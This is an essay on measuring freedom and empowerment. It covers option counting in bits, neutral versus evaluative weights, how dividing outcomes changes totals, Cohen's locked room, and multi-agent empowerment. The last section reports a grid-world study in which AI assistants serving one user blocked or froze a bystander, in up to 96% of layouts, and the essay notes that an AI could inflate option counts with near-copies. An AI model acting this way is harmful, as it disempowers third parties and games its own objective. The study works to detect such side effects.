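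Discounting causes a smaller error. Suppose Ana orders one of 4 books and one of 2 films, both for delivery tomorrow, and γ is 0.9. Her capability is 0.9 for each book, for each film, and for any book and film together, because both arrive tomorrow. Multiplying the separate capabilities counts the delay twice and gives 0.81 for the pair. At ζ = 2, her power over both orders is 2.70 bits, but the separate powers add up to 2.39. The multiplication behind I7 is therefore exact only when γ is 1, which Heitzig and Potham's axioms for C exclude. With γ = 0.99, the gap in this example is only 0.03 bits.

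When one choice changes what another can achieve, you can't just add the logarithms of the number of options in each. Suppose Ana can take the bus to the city or the car to the sea on Saturday, and the bus to the city or the car to the hills on Sunday. Each day on its own gives her 1 bit. If she has fuel for only one drive, she can't combine the sea with the hills, so she has three possible weekends, or 1.58 bits instead of 2.

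Adding can also give too low a figure. To reach an island, Ana needs a bus to the harbour and a ferry ticket, and neither is any use without the other. Each alone adds 0 bits to staying at home, but together they add 1. In either case, we have to work out which combinations are possible before taking the logarithm. This becomes harder when the choices belong to different people, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for one agent's empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

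## Which outcomes should count, and how finely to divide them

Somebody has to list the outcomes before any formula can weigh them. Two people who accept the same formula can still disagree about whether the clinic should count for more than the cinema, or whether reaching the city by nine and reaching it by ten are one outcome or two. These disagreements are connected, because dividing an outcome more finely gives it more weight.

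### The case for neutral weights

Carter holds that freedom has value whatever it is a freedom to do. He calls this its non-specific value, and contrasts it with specific value, such as the worth of being able to practise a religion. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, by the philosopher Michael Garnett, collects five reasons for not relying only on our own judgements of worth:

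- Those judgements may be mistaken.
- Even a correct judgement isn't knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice.
- Everyone can learn from other people's experiments.
- Acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life.
- It is wrong to coerce people for reasons that they reasonably reject.

An argument from these reasons to neutral weights could run as follows:

1. People have reason to want options whose worth nobody can yet judge reliably.
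2. Having options is therefore valuable in a way that their known worth doesn't explain.
3. A measure of freedom should register this value.
4. Weights based on current judgements of worth miss it wherever those judgements are mistaken.
5. So the weights should not depend on worth.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion. Garnett quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who accepts that people sometimes misjudge the worth of a freedom but adds that they very often judge it correctly. If so, the risk of error is a reason to give some weight to options we think worthless, but not as much as we give to options we have good reason to value.

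Carter, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, also argues that most accounts are inconsistent, because they let other goods affect how much freedom a person has but not whether she is free to do a particular thing. For example, whether Ben is free to walk to the shop depends on whether anything stops him, not on the worth of shopping. It does seem odd for worth to matter only when we add up a person's freedoms. But facts about what she is free to do don't settle how much each freedom counts, so equal weights need a defence as much as unequal ones do.

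### The case for evaluative weights

Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, contrasts the freedom that people lose at traffic lights with freedom of religion. The contrast supports an argument against neutral weights:

1. Traffic lights restrict more acts than a ban on a religion does, since drivers meet them many times a day.
2. A neutral count of restricted acts therefore makes the lights the greater loss of freedom.
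3. Almost everyone thinks that the ban is the greater loss.
4. The ban is worse because religion matters more to people's purposes, so the weights have to reflect what matters.

A defender of neutral weights can explain part of this without mentioning purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes Carter's view that a law backed by punishment removes combinations of actions. Someone who worships illegally can't also do the things that prison would prevent, and years in prison rule out far more than a minute at a red light. But this explanation no longer works if the penalty for praying and the penalty for ignoring a red light are the same small fine, and the ban on prayer still seems the greater loss.

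Sen's best-known example, which Silva-Leander recalls in *Measuring Freedom*, supports the same conclusion. It compares a starving man with a fasting man. Neither eats, but the fasting man could. If we replaced the fasting man's option of eating with an option to recite the alphabet, he would have just as many options, but he would be starving. The example shows that options not taken can matter, and suggests that their content matters too.

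Garnett thinks we can accept all this and still keep worth separate from amount. Having better apples doesn't mean having more apples, though it may make a person better off for apples overall. He proposes judging a person's position by the number of her options, their variety and their specific value, with weights that depend on how strong we think the reasons for neutrality are.

Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, rejects the separation and holds that how free a person is depends partly on the worth of her freedoms and partly on their physical extent. One comparison is with food, which we measure in calories instead of by how full it makes us, probably because rich societies worry more about obesity than hunger. This is a fair example of values guiding the choice of a unit, but it doesn't show that worth belongs inside the measure, because once we have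 chosen calories, we can count them without deciding whether a meal is good.

### Can a neutral measure account for variety?

Carter tried to show that a neutral measure could give less weight to near-duplicates without anyone judging which options are alike. He measures freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can bring about. In his example, as Garnett reports it, the first brand of washing powder lets a shopper wash her clothes. A second brand adds almost nothing except the ability to take a different box off the shelf, so twenty-one brands need not give three times as much freedom as seven.

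Kramer found that this conflicts with Carter's own formula, which counts the combinations of actions that a person can perform together. Washing clothes appears in one combination with the first brand and in another with the second, so the formula counts it twice. Carter agreed in 2004 and said the formula was at fault.

Repairing the formula wouldn't be enough. Garnett compares a list of fifty different wines with a list of fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. The first list is clearly more varied, yet drinking a chianti has much the same physical effects as drinking a merlot. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, argues more generally that a measure that excludes values can't properly account for variety, because variety depends on whether options differ significantly, and significance is a matter of value.

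Carter comes closest to an answer in his reply to Sugden, who asked why a measure of freedom should describe the world as a physicist would rather than as a biologist or an artist would. Carter says that liberals can choose the physical measure for liberal reasons, while the measure itself favours no way of life. This may justify using physics, but it doesn't give the two wine lists different scores.

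Judging variety is still less contentious than judging worth. Garnett points out that two people can agree that a choice between two packets of the same contraceptive is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, yet disagree about which choice is more valuable. Other cases are harder, since an official who thinks all churches are much the same would see little loss of variety in closing all but one. Garnett therefore keeps a plain count as one part of his measure.

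### Trivial, unwanted and harmful options

Both neutral and evaluative weights give too much weight to trivial options. Garnett imagines choosing a can of Coke from a fridge that holds 50 identical cans or from one that holds 500. Measured in bits, the larger fridge adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, as much as going from one possible destination to ten. Even if a can weighs only one hundredth as much as a trip to the sea, the 450 extra cans add as much as four and a half trips. They should not be added at all, so this case favours a discount for duplicates over either kind of weight.

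Options that nobody would take are harder for the neutral side. Few people think that the option of being beheaded at dawn adds to anyone's freedom in a way worth having. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* states a narrower version of the standard liberal claim, that freedom of choice is good in itself at least when there are two or more options that a person could rationally prefer. Someone who accepts this can give the beheading no weight, but then needs a standard for what it is rational to prefer.

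Weights based on what the person actually wants go too far in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a contented slave, who would count as perfectly free if freedom meant being able to do what one desires. This objection applies only to weights based on present desires. Weights could instead be based on what the person might come to want, what a reasonable person would want or what is really worth having.

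The two sides disagree most about options to harm others. Heitzig and Potham treat all goals alike, so being able to injure somebody adds to a person's power. They hypothesize, without formal analysis, that their AI system would still withhold dangerous means because it also accounts for what would happen next. They expect it to give a person the means to harm herself only if it predicted that she most probably wouldn't use them, and to be even less likely to provide the means to harm others.

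Adding up bits shows how much the result depends on the forecast. Suppose Ana has seven options and a weapon would add an eighth, which is worth 0.19 bits. If she used it, Ben would go from four options to one and lose 2 bits. Giving her the weapon then raises the expected total whenever the chance that she uses it is below about 10%. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the chance would have to be lower, because people with few options get more weight, but the ability to attack Ben would still count as a gain for Ana.

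An evaluative weight of zero would remove that gain. A negative weight would be a mistake, since a law against assault would then make Ana freer by removing an option. But even a weight of zero would fail to record the loss from a ban on "harmful" sermons, as with the religion that a government considers worthless. It seems better to record the loss and justify the ban by what it prevents. When the aim is to decide what to provide, though, a weight of zero for weapons is easier to defend than a forecast that Ana will behave.

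### One goal or many?

Suppose a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and someone rewrites the list to split one goal into m variants. She could already choose among these variants, so what she can do has not changed. But the list now has k − 1 old goals and m new ones, so her bits of choice rise from log₂ k to log₂(k + m − 1).

If Ana can reach the city, the sea, the hills and the lake, she has 4 options, or 2 bits. Dividing "the sea" into five stretches of beach gives her 8 options, or 3 bits, and dividing it into thirteen gives her 16 options, or 4 bits. Finer divisions can keep raising the number of bits without limit, although the logarithm slows the increase.

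Splitting an option into m variants has the same effect on the count as giving it a weight of m. A town that thinks religion matters three times as much as swimming can give it triple weight in an apparently neutral count by listing prayer, services and festivals separately. If every option splits into the same number of variants, everyone's bits rise by the same amount and no ranking changes. Rankings can change only when some options are split more finely than others.

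Splitting can also lower the total. Suppose we replace "the sea" in the list with "the sea in sunshine" and "the sea under cloud", and each kind of weather is equally likely. Ana can't control the weather, so her capability for each is 0.5. In Heitzig and Potham's power formula with ζ = 2, each variant adds 0.25, so together they add 0.5, whereas the single goal added 1. Her power falls from 2 bits to about 1.81, although she can still go to the sea whenever she likes.

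### The principle of indifference

Probability theory has a version of the same problem. Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of n possibilities gives each a probability of 1/n. If the possibilities for Ana's next trip are "the sea" and "somewhere else", the sea gets one half, but if "somewhere else" is divided into "the city" and "the hills", the sea gets one third. The probability depends on how the possibilities are described, even though the person knows the same things about Ana in both cases.

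Equal weights on outcomes have the same weakness. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom requires that power not depend on which goals a person can attain, but we can't use it to decide what counts as one goal.

Dividing everything as finely as possible doesn't help either. Suppose a 60-kilometre journey can take anything from one hour to two. If we divide the range of times into equal steps, half of the options take less than an hour and a half. If we instead divide the range of speeds, from 30 to 60 kilometres an hour, into equal steps, two thirds of the options take less than an hour and a half, because that time corresponds to 40 kilometres an hour. Making the steps smaller doesn't remove this difference.

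According to Garnett, Sugden concludes from difficulties of this kind that any division of options is either arbitrary or based on assumptions about what people normally or reasonably choose, and therefore biased against original choices. Garnett replies that we can use our reasons for valuing opportunity to decide which description to use. Those reasons probably do justify classifying jobs by the kind of work rather than by their first letter, but it is much less clear that we can use them to decide how many stretches of beach to count.

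### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They write that a separate list of goals is open to error and manipulation, for instance because some goals are much broader than others or come in many more variations. They propose dropping the list and treating each state in the AI system's model of the world as a possible goal.

When the states form a tree, so that there is only one route to each, and the person pursues a distant state one step at a time, power follows a simple recursion:

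2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here p(s′) is the probability that the person gets to s′ next if she tries to. The 1 counts the state she is already in. If every move is certain and we ignore discounting, the recursion counts that state and all the states she could reach later. Using the recursion saves computing time because the program no longer has to go through the goals one by one. It also stops anyone from adding goals to a list by hand.

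But the total now depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Ana is at home and can go to the city, the sea or the hills. A coarse model has 4 states, so her total is 2 bits, and closing the road to the hills lowers her total by 0.42 bits. A model that divides the city into 12 districts has 15 states, and the same closure lowers it by only 0.10 bits. The hills matter to her as much as before, and the loss is smaller only because the model's builder had a more detailed map of the city.

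Recording time in more detail has a similar effect. Suppose a bus carries Ana along a route with no chance to get off, and the model records 15 stops. Those stops and her starting point make 16 states, which is worth 4 bits without discounting. If the model records only the start and the end, the ride is worth 1 bit, although she has no choice in either case.

A rule requiring a uniform level of detail would have to specify what should be uniform. A grid of equal squares gives a large empty moor more states than a small town centre, while a model with equal numbers of residents per state gives the town centre more. In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail among the things that independent critics should examine, and warn that choices about detail and goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models.

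### Three remedies

Similarity weights discount the variants directly. If five stretches of beach are identical in every respect that counts, an attribute measure gives Ana the same total as before, and if they differ slightly, the total rises slightly. The method assumes that someone can say which differences count. The physical facts alone can't settle this, since any two options differ in some way, even if only in where a can is placed in the fridge.

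With a distribution over tastes, we consider how likely people are to care about the difference. If Ana has a 0.3 chance of wanting the sea, the five stretches of beach should share that 0.3 between them. The method then gives the same answer before and after the split, but we have to know the chances independently of the list. If we gave every listed outcome an equal chance, the sea's share would rise from one quarter to five eighths. Heitzig and Potham mention an extension that estimates people's goals, which would give better chances and update them as the system learns, but their main proposal doesn't use these estimates.

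Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, combines both ideas by treating one part of the value of freedom as based on preferences and another part as intrinsic. Sher also discusses the value judgements this approach requires. Anyone using it must still decide which tastes and differences matter.

Publishing a list of basic capabilities, such as being able to reach a doctor, earn a living and take part in public life, makes those decisions public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a related view to Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls, who treat claims about equal or maximal liberty as claims about whether people have an adequate list of specific liberties, chosen for reasons other than the value of liberty. Martha Nussbaum suggests drawing the values from what people with different reasonable outlooks can all endorse. This assumes they can agree on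 enough to make a useful list. Heitzig and Potham also object that such lists are difficult to compile and that an AI system would need to understand them deeply.

A list doesn't remove the division problem if we add up its entries, because "health" could be one entry or three, such as nutrition, shelter and medical care. The problem disappears only if each entry is a minimum that everyone must reach. Splitting "health" into three minimums that are together equivalent to the original doesn't change who meets them. But we can't use minimums alone to compare two people who have reached them all, or two plans that both leave someone short.

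A town could reasonably start with a short list of minimums, because residents can read and argue about it. It could then use similarity weights to compare what people have beyond those minimums. A distribution over tastes is probably more practical for an AI system that has to compare thousands of possible situations, but the system's users would find it much harder to check.

### Who writes the list?

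Someone who decides how to describe the options after seeing the plans can often determine which plan wins. Suppose one plan lets Ana reach the city and the sea, and another lets her reach the city, the hills and the lake. The second plan leads by 3 options to 2. If an official who prefers the first plan divides the sea into swimming, sailing and walking on the beach, the first plan leads by 4 to 3.

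If each of two option sets contains something the other lacks, we can put either set ahead by dividing that option into enough variants. We can't put the smaller set ahead if the larger one contains everything in it, because the larger set gains every variant that the smaller one gains. So if the way options are divided can change, the only safe comparisons are between a set and a larger set that contains it. Klemisch-Ahlert's comparisons without weights have the same limit, as we should expect if dividing an option is a way of weighting it.

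A party can also hide a loss by creating real but trivial options. Garnett imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but offers many fonts and layouts for the licence. If the state used to permit two kinds of marriage with one design and now permits one kind with ten designs, the number of options has risen from 2 to 10. An AI system that maximised the number of options could do the same by filling a menu with near-copies. Heitzig and Potham's measure would discourage this only if longer menus led people to make enough extra mistakes.

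Some precautions take fairly little effort. The town can settle the list of outcomes before it sees the plans, use the same list for all of them, and check whether the ranking changes when it divides the outcomes more coarsely or finely. It can also have someone other than the plan's sponsor write the list. These steps make it harder to tailor the list to one plan, but they don't protect people whose options were missing or grouped together from the start, so those people need a way to object before the town adds anything up.

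## When one person's options depend on what others do

Even a careful list of each resident's outcomes doesn't show which combinations can happen. Under Plan C, Ana and Ben can each drive to the sea, but the car carries only one person. Options of different people are compossible if they can all be exercised together. When they aren't, adding up each person's options may give the wrong total for what the people can do together.

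### The locked room

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Schmidt (2020) uses it in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* to test theories of freedom. Ten people are in a room with one locked door. Any of them can pick up a key and open it, but the door lets only that person through and then shuts for good. Nobody leaves, so each prisoner seems free to go, yet at most one of them can. Cohen concluded that the ten are individually free but collectively unfree. He thought the same was true of workers under capitalism, since any one of them might rise out of the working class, but they couldn't all do so.

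Each of the ten prisoners has two options, to stay or to leave, which is 1 bit. If their choices were independent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint outcomes, or 10 bits. But only 11 joint outcomes are possible, because either everyone stays or exactly one prisoner leaves. This is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

Cohen's case threatens individualism, the claim that a group's freedom or power depends only on the amounts its members have. Compare the locked room with an open room, which people can leave one after another without shutting anyone in:

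1. A person is free to leave if nobody would stop her.
2. Since nobody else goes for the door, each of the ten is free to leave the locked room.
3. Each of the ten would also be free to leave the open room.
4. So each has about as much freedom in one room as in the other.
5. If individualism is true, the group therefore has about as much freedom in one room as in the other.
6. But the group is clearly freer in the open room.
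7. So individualism is false.

Cohen accepts this conclusion. Carter and Schmidt want to keep individualism, so they have to find something each prisoner lacks in the locked room.

Schmidt gives two main reasons for keeping individualism. The first is that freedom is valuable because it is valuable for individuals, for instance by letting them pursue their own plans as their tastes change. The second is that anyone who adds collective freedoms to the total has to decide which collectives count. A person belongs to a class and perhaps a church, but also to the group of everyone who shares her surname. Individualism avoids this decision because it counts joint activities through the freedoms of the people who take part. For example, a skater's freedom to dance in a formation depends on the other skaters, but it is still one of her own freedoms.

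### How likely are the others to leave?

Carter replies to Cohen that any truth in claims about collective unfreedom can be restated as a claim about the unfreedom of individuals. "The ten can't all leave" implies that each prisoner is unable to leave if somebody else does. Carter's measure of freedom also accounts for probability, so a prisoner has less freedom if others are likely to reach the door before her.

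How much less depends on what the others do. Suppose that each of the ten tries to leave with probability q, independently, and that a random draw decides who gets out if several try. The chance that somebody leaves is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. By symmetry, each prisoner has a tenth of that chance, and she leaves only if she tries. Dividing by q gives her chance of success when she does try:

(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)/(10q).

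| Chance that each of the others tries | Chance that a person who tries succeeds | Sum of the ten chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

If each of the others is as likely to try to leave as not, Carter can say that every prisoner is much less free than she would be in the open room. Schmidt, following Kramer, objects that this difference disappears if nobody else ever tries, because a prisoner who tries then has a 100% chance of getting out in both rooms. The objection applies to Cohen's example because he stipulated that nobody leaves.

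The sum of individual power can even fall below the power of the group. This example gives each prisoner two goals, "be outside" and "be inside", and uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with an exponent of 2 and no discounting. If nobody else tries, each prisoner has 1 bit and the sum is 10 bits, far more than the group's 3.46. If each of the others tries half the time, each prisoner has only log₂(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits, and the sum is less than 0.6 bits.

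Forecasting who will try to leave seems the wrong way to judge freedom here. Suppose all ten long to get out but stay because they refuse to trap one another. The forecast would then contain no attempts, so each would count as completely free to leave, even though they hold back because of how the door works.

It is better to ask how many people could get what they want. If each prisoner has an even chance of wanting to leave, then on average 5 of the ten want to stay, and they can. In the locked room, one person can leave and almost always at least one wants to, so about 6 of the ten can get what they want. In the open room, all ten can. If everyone wants to leave, the totals are 1 in the locked room and 10 in the open room. The totals differ even if nobody tries to leave.

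This calculation partly supports Carter, because it adds up only what happens to individuals. But we can't do it from ten separate option sets, because we also have to know that one departure rules out the others. So Cohen is right that a list of what each person could do alone leaves something out.

### Can a society's total freedom change?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner held that a group's total freedom is constant, so people can only redistribute it. According to the blog post *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), he thought a person is free to act only if she has "actual or subjunctive possession" of the action's physical components, meaning that she has them or would have them if she tried to act. Two people can't possess the same thing at the same time, so it may seem that whatever freedom one person gains, someone else must lose.

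*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* considers the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed about 12% of the population. On Steiner's view, this didn't increase total freedom, because slaveholders' loss of control over other people's labour cancelled the gain. He could still condemn slavery, because he didn't think justice required a larger total. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* quotes him: "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom." He thought justice was about how those restrictions ought to be arranged.

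Carter objects that Steiner confuses the number of actions a possible world can contain with the number of freedoms it can contain. Suppose that the key to the locked room belongs to one prisoner and guards stop anyone else from using it. Then only that prisoner is free to leave. If the guards instead let anyone use the key, and nobody is about to use it, all ten prisoners are free to leave. There are then ten freedoms to leave instead of one, although at most one prisoner can actually leave in either case.

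Steiner's mistake seems to be in how he treats "subjunctive" possession. Only one prisoner can hold the key at a time, but it can be true of all ten that each would get it if she reached for it. As the table shows, his claim would hold if everyone tried to leave, because the ten chances would then add up to 1, as they do when one person owns the key. With fewer attempts, the sum is larger. So Carter is right that the total can vary, and property rules are one of the things that change it.

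### Power over the other prisoners

Schmidt locates the missing individual unfreedom in the prisoners' power over one another. He relies on republican theories of freedom, which hold that a person is less free if someone else has the power to interfere with her choices and she does not control that power. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, and it doesn't require actual interference. For example, a slave with a kind master may be able to do many things, but only as long as the master allows it.

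In the locked room, but not in the open one, any prisoner can shut the other nine in forever by walking out. So each prisoner is less free in the locked room, and the group's total freedom is lower, even if everyone stays where they are. This explains the difference between the rooms without giving up individualism.

Schmidt thinks a prisoner has too little control even though she can protect herself by leaving first, because doing so would trap nine people. He compares her to a woman who can stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him. And once someone else has left, she can't undo that or penalize him.

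A simpler individualist reply would be that nobody is free to do something unless everyone can do it together. This distinguishes the two rooms, but as the philosopher John Gray pointed out, it also implies that telephone subscribers are unfree because the network can't carry all their calls at once. Schmidt avoids this result because other subscribers could block a call only by acting together, which they rarely do. Carter avoids it too by using probabilities. If a network has 100 lines for 1,000 subscribers, and each is on the phone 1% of the time at random, a caller will practically always get through.

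Kramer explains the difference between the rooms by the quality of the options. A prisoner in the locked room can leave only by trapping the others, and Kramer thinks this option is worth less than leaving without harming anyone. Schmidt tests this explanation with another case. Suppose nine of the prisoners are guilty and one is innocent. When somebody leaves, the guilty prisoners who remain will serve exactly the sentences they deserve, but the innocent one, if she remains, will never get out. She has to wait two hours before she may leave. Her leaving would do no injustice, so Kramer's explanation gives no reason to value her option less. Yet she will lose that option if any of the other nine decides to leave during those two hours.

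This is a good argument that dependence on other people matters separately from the harm one's own choice would do. But domination may not cover everything that is wrong with the locked room. If the door let five people out before it shut, no single prisoner could trap anyone, since that would take five departures. By Schmidt's reasoning about telephones, power that people have only when they act together is weak, so there should be little domination, yet if all ten prisoners wanted to leave, five would be left behind.

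Counting joint outcomes doesn't reveal this problem either. Up to five of ten people can leave in 638 ways, or 9.32 bits, compared with 10 bits for the open room. Most of those bits record which people leave, and give little information about how many people who want to leave have to stay. Counting the people who could get what they want does reveal the problem, since the count is 5 for this door and 10 for the open room.

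### Two switches and two keys

Sums can be too high or too low even with only two people. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a switch for the same light, and flipping either switch changes whether the light is on. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana can decide whether the light is on, so she has 1 bit. The same is true of Ben if Ana leaves hers alone. These add up to 2 bits, but together Ana and Ben have only 1, because the light has only two states.

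Now suppose a vault opens only if both Ana and Ben turn their keys. If Ben doesn't turn his, nothing Ana does makes a difference, so she has 0 bits. Ben also has 0 if she doesn't turn hers. But together they can decide whether the vault opens, which is 1 bit. The keys are therefore like the bus out and the bus back, whereas the switches are like the coffee and tea at breakfast.

These totals also depend on what we assume about the other person. The table gives each person's empowerment when the other behaves as described.

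| Case | Each person's bits | Sum | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, and the other leaves the switch alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Light, and the other flips the switch half the time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vault, and the other doesn't turn the key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vault, and the other turns the key half the time | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Vault, and the other always turns the key | 1 | 2 | 1 |

So the sum isn't always too high for switches or too low for keys. If Ben flips his switch at random, an observer can't learn anything from the light about what Ana did.

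Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, treat such cases as a single communication channel with several senders. Two switches on one light are among their examples. For two people A and B and a later state R, they take from information theory the limits

R_A ≤ I(A; R | B), R_B ≤ I(B; R | A), R_A + R_B ≤ I(A, B; R).

R_A and R_B are the amounts of information each person sends through the state. I(A; R | B) is the information A's action carries about the state to someone who already knows B's action, and I(A, B; R) is the information both actions carry together. With the light, Ana and Ben can each send up to 1 bit, but their amounts can't add up to more than 1 bit, which they can divide in any proportion.

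The joint figure depends on whether people can coordinate. Suppose Ana and Ben vote between the sea and the hills, and a fair coin decides if they disagree, as in another example from Capdepuy and colleagues. If they vote independently, they can have at most 0.5 bits together, because the coin decides half the time. If they agree beforehand, they can always vote the same way, and they have 1 bit. In a numerical search of small channels with two users, the researchers never found coordination more than doubling the total, but they did not prove that it can't.

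The prisoners in the locked room have 3.46 bits if they can agree on who will leave. If each tries independently with the same probability, they have at most about 2.8 bits, because several may try at once and the draw then determines who leaves.

Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents in a corridor where they can't occupy the same tile. If the agents stand next to each other and can only move left or right, they have 2 bits together, the same as two agents that never meet. Collisions don't reduce the total, because they leave the agents in positions that no other pair of moves produces. If each agent can also stay put, agents two tiles apart have log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits together. Adjacent agents have only 2.5 bits if they act independently and 2.58 if they coordinate. Giving both agents another option therefore increased the total but also made their options interfere with each other.

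### One car for two people

Plan C gives Ana and Ben four options each, two of which need the car. They can't both take the car, so four of the 4 × 4 = 16 joint outcomes are impossible. That leaves 12, which lowers the total from 4 bits to 3.58. Plan B also has 12 joint outcomes, four for Ana times three for Ben, so Plan C's lead in bits came entirely from counting the four impossible outcomes.

With the same chances as before, each resident wants the sea or the hills, and so needs the car, half the time. If their wants are independent, both need it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and then one of them misses out. Expected satisfaction under Plan C is therefore 2.0 − 0.25 = 1.75, which is now slightly below Plan B's 1.8.

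This small lead depends on the assumption that Ana and Ben need the car independently of each other. If sunny weather makes both of them want the sea, they will need it on the same days more often. If they always need it on the same days, Plan C scores only 1.5. If Ben works on the days when Ana wants to drive, they may never clash, and Plan C is back at 2.0. Plan C beats Plan B whenever the chance of a clash is below 20%. To estimate that chance, the town has to know which days each resident would drive, not just how often.

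The total also doesn't depend on who gets the car when both need it. If Ana always has priority, she scores 1.0 and Ben scores 0.75. If they toss a coin, each scores 0.875. Choosing between these rules requires a view on how much each person's options should count.

### Measuring a group's power directly

One way to avoid the errors of adding is to treat the group as a single agent. *Empowerment* explains that we can always combine several actuators, the parts through which an agent acts, into one variable. We can do the same with Ana's and Ben's switches, then calculate the capacity between their combined actions and what happens next. This correctly gives 1 bit for the light and 1 for the vault.

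The calculation becomes impractical as the group grows, because each added person multiplies the number of joint actions. There are 1,024 joint actions when ten people have two options each, and about 10¹⁸ when thirty people have four options each.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* offers an approximation that takes less computation and keeps a separate figure for each agent. It treats the effects of everyone else's actions as noise and looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing only its own behavior. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents. For the paper's simulated flock of 125, that means 15,500 effects of one agent on another, which is manageable.

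The resulting figures still don't add up to the power of the group. In the two-switch example, one equilibrium has Ana and Ben both flipping at random, which leaves each with 0 bits. In another, Ana flips at random while Ben does nothing, which gives her 1 bit and him 0. The paper cites conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, but this example doesn't meet them.

A direct measure can also make a group look powerful when most of its members are not. Suppose one of the ten prisoners controls the door and decides who, if anyone, leaves. There are still 11 possible outcomes, so the group has 3.46 bits, although the other nine prisoners have no say. Treating the group as one agent hides this, because it assumes that everyone acts on a shared plan. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports simulations of two agents that were tied together and each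 sought its own empowerment. They cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when they weren't, one came to dominate the other.

We also face Schmidt's problem of selecting which groups to count. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, and adding a household's power to that of the town that contains it counts some options twice. A town can avoid much of this problem by using joint option sets only to see which combinations are possible, and then recording what each person can get. It needs to work out combinations only for people who share something scarce, such as Ana and Ben with their car, and can treat everyone else's choices as separate.

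## What happened when assistants maximised one person's options, or the sum

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant and Ben doesn't. An assistant that works to keep Ana's options open has a reason to keep the shared car free for her, even if this disrupts Ben's trips. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. They used small simulated worlds to test how often an assistant does this kind of damage, and whether maximising a sum that includes the other person's options helps.

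### The grid worlds

Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes and three simulated agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal square, get a reward of 1 on arrival, and then receive a new goal elsewhere. A box in the way stops them. Only the assistant learns, by trial and error over many 50-step episodes.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. The weakest assistant can only push boxes next to it, and the next can also pull them. The third has no body on the grid and can move any box at any time. The fourth can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

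They trained assistants with two objectives. The first was to maximise the user's influence over the near future, without using any information about goals. The second was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

### Measuring a loss of influence

The measure of influence is the mutual information between a person's actions and the state three steps later:

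E = I(A₀, A₁, A₂; S₃ | S₀ = s).

This is how many bits of information the actions give about the later state, given the starting state s. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of acting, whereas Yang and colleagues use the quantity for a given way of acting. They add it up over an episode, discounting later steps slightly. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

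The procedure they use to estimate influence is narrower than the formula. It tries each possible first action, lets everyone move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. Suppose someone in a long corridor takes three steps, each either left or right. She can end on any of four squares, so her empowerment is 2 bits. But her first step alone gives only 0.31 bits of information about where she will be after two more random steps.

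The estimates use random moves because a person who always takes the shortest path hardly varies her actions, so the formula applied to her real behaviour would give her almost no influence even on an open field. However, the assistant also moves at random in these estimates, so they capture obstacles it has already created but not how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

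### How often the bystander lost influence

The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's influence | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

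The standard errors are 4 to 5 percentage points, or 2 for the 96%.

The rates in the first two rows don't show that assistance usually harms bystanders, because the definition counts any drop below the random assistant, however small. An assistant that made no systematic difference to the bystander could fall below that baseline in about half the layouts by chance. The differences between the two objectives in these rows also aren't statistically significant.

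The last two rows are better evidence, because changing the objective made a large difference in the same layouts. Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment depends on what the assistant has learned to do and not just on the layout. A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. When the assistant maximised the user's influence, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once it could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with this ability has more ways to help the user and is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

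When assistants can freeze the bystander, the baseline assistant, which acts at random, will sometimes do so. This makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison. In 96% of layouts, the goal-inferring assistant still left the bystander with less influence than the random one did.

### Blocking, trapping and freezing

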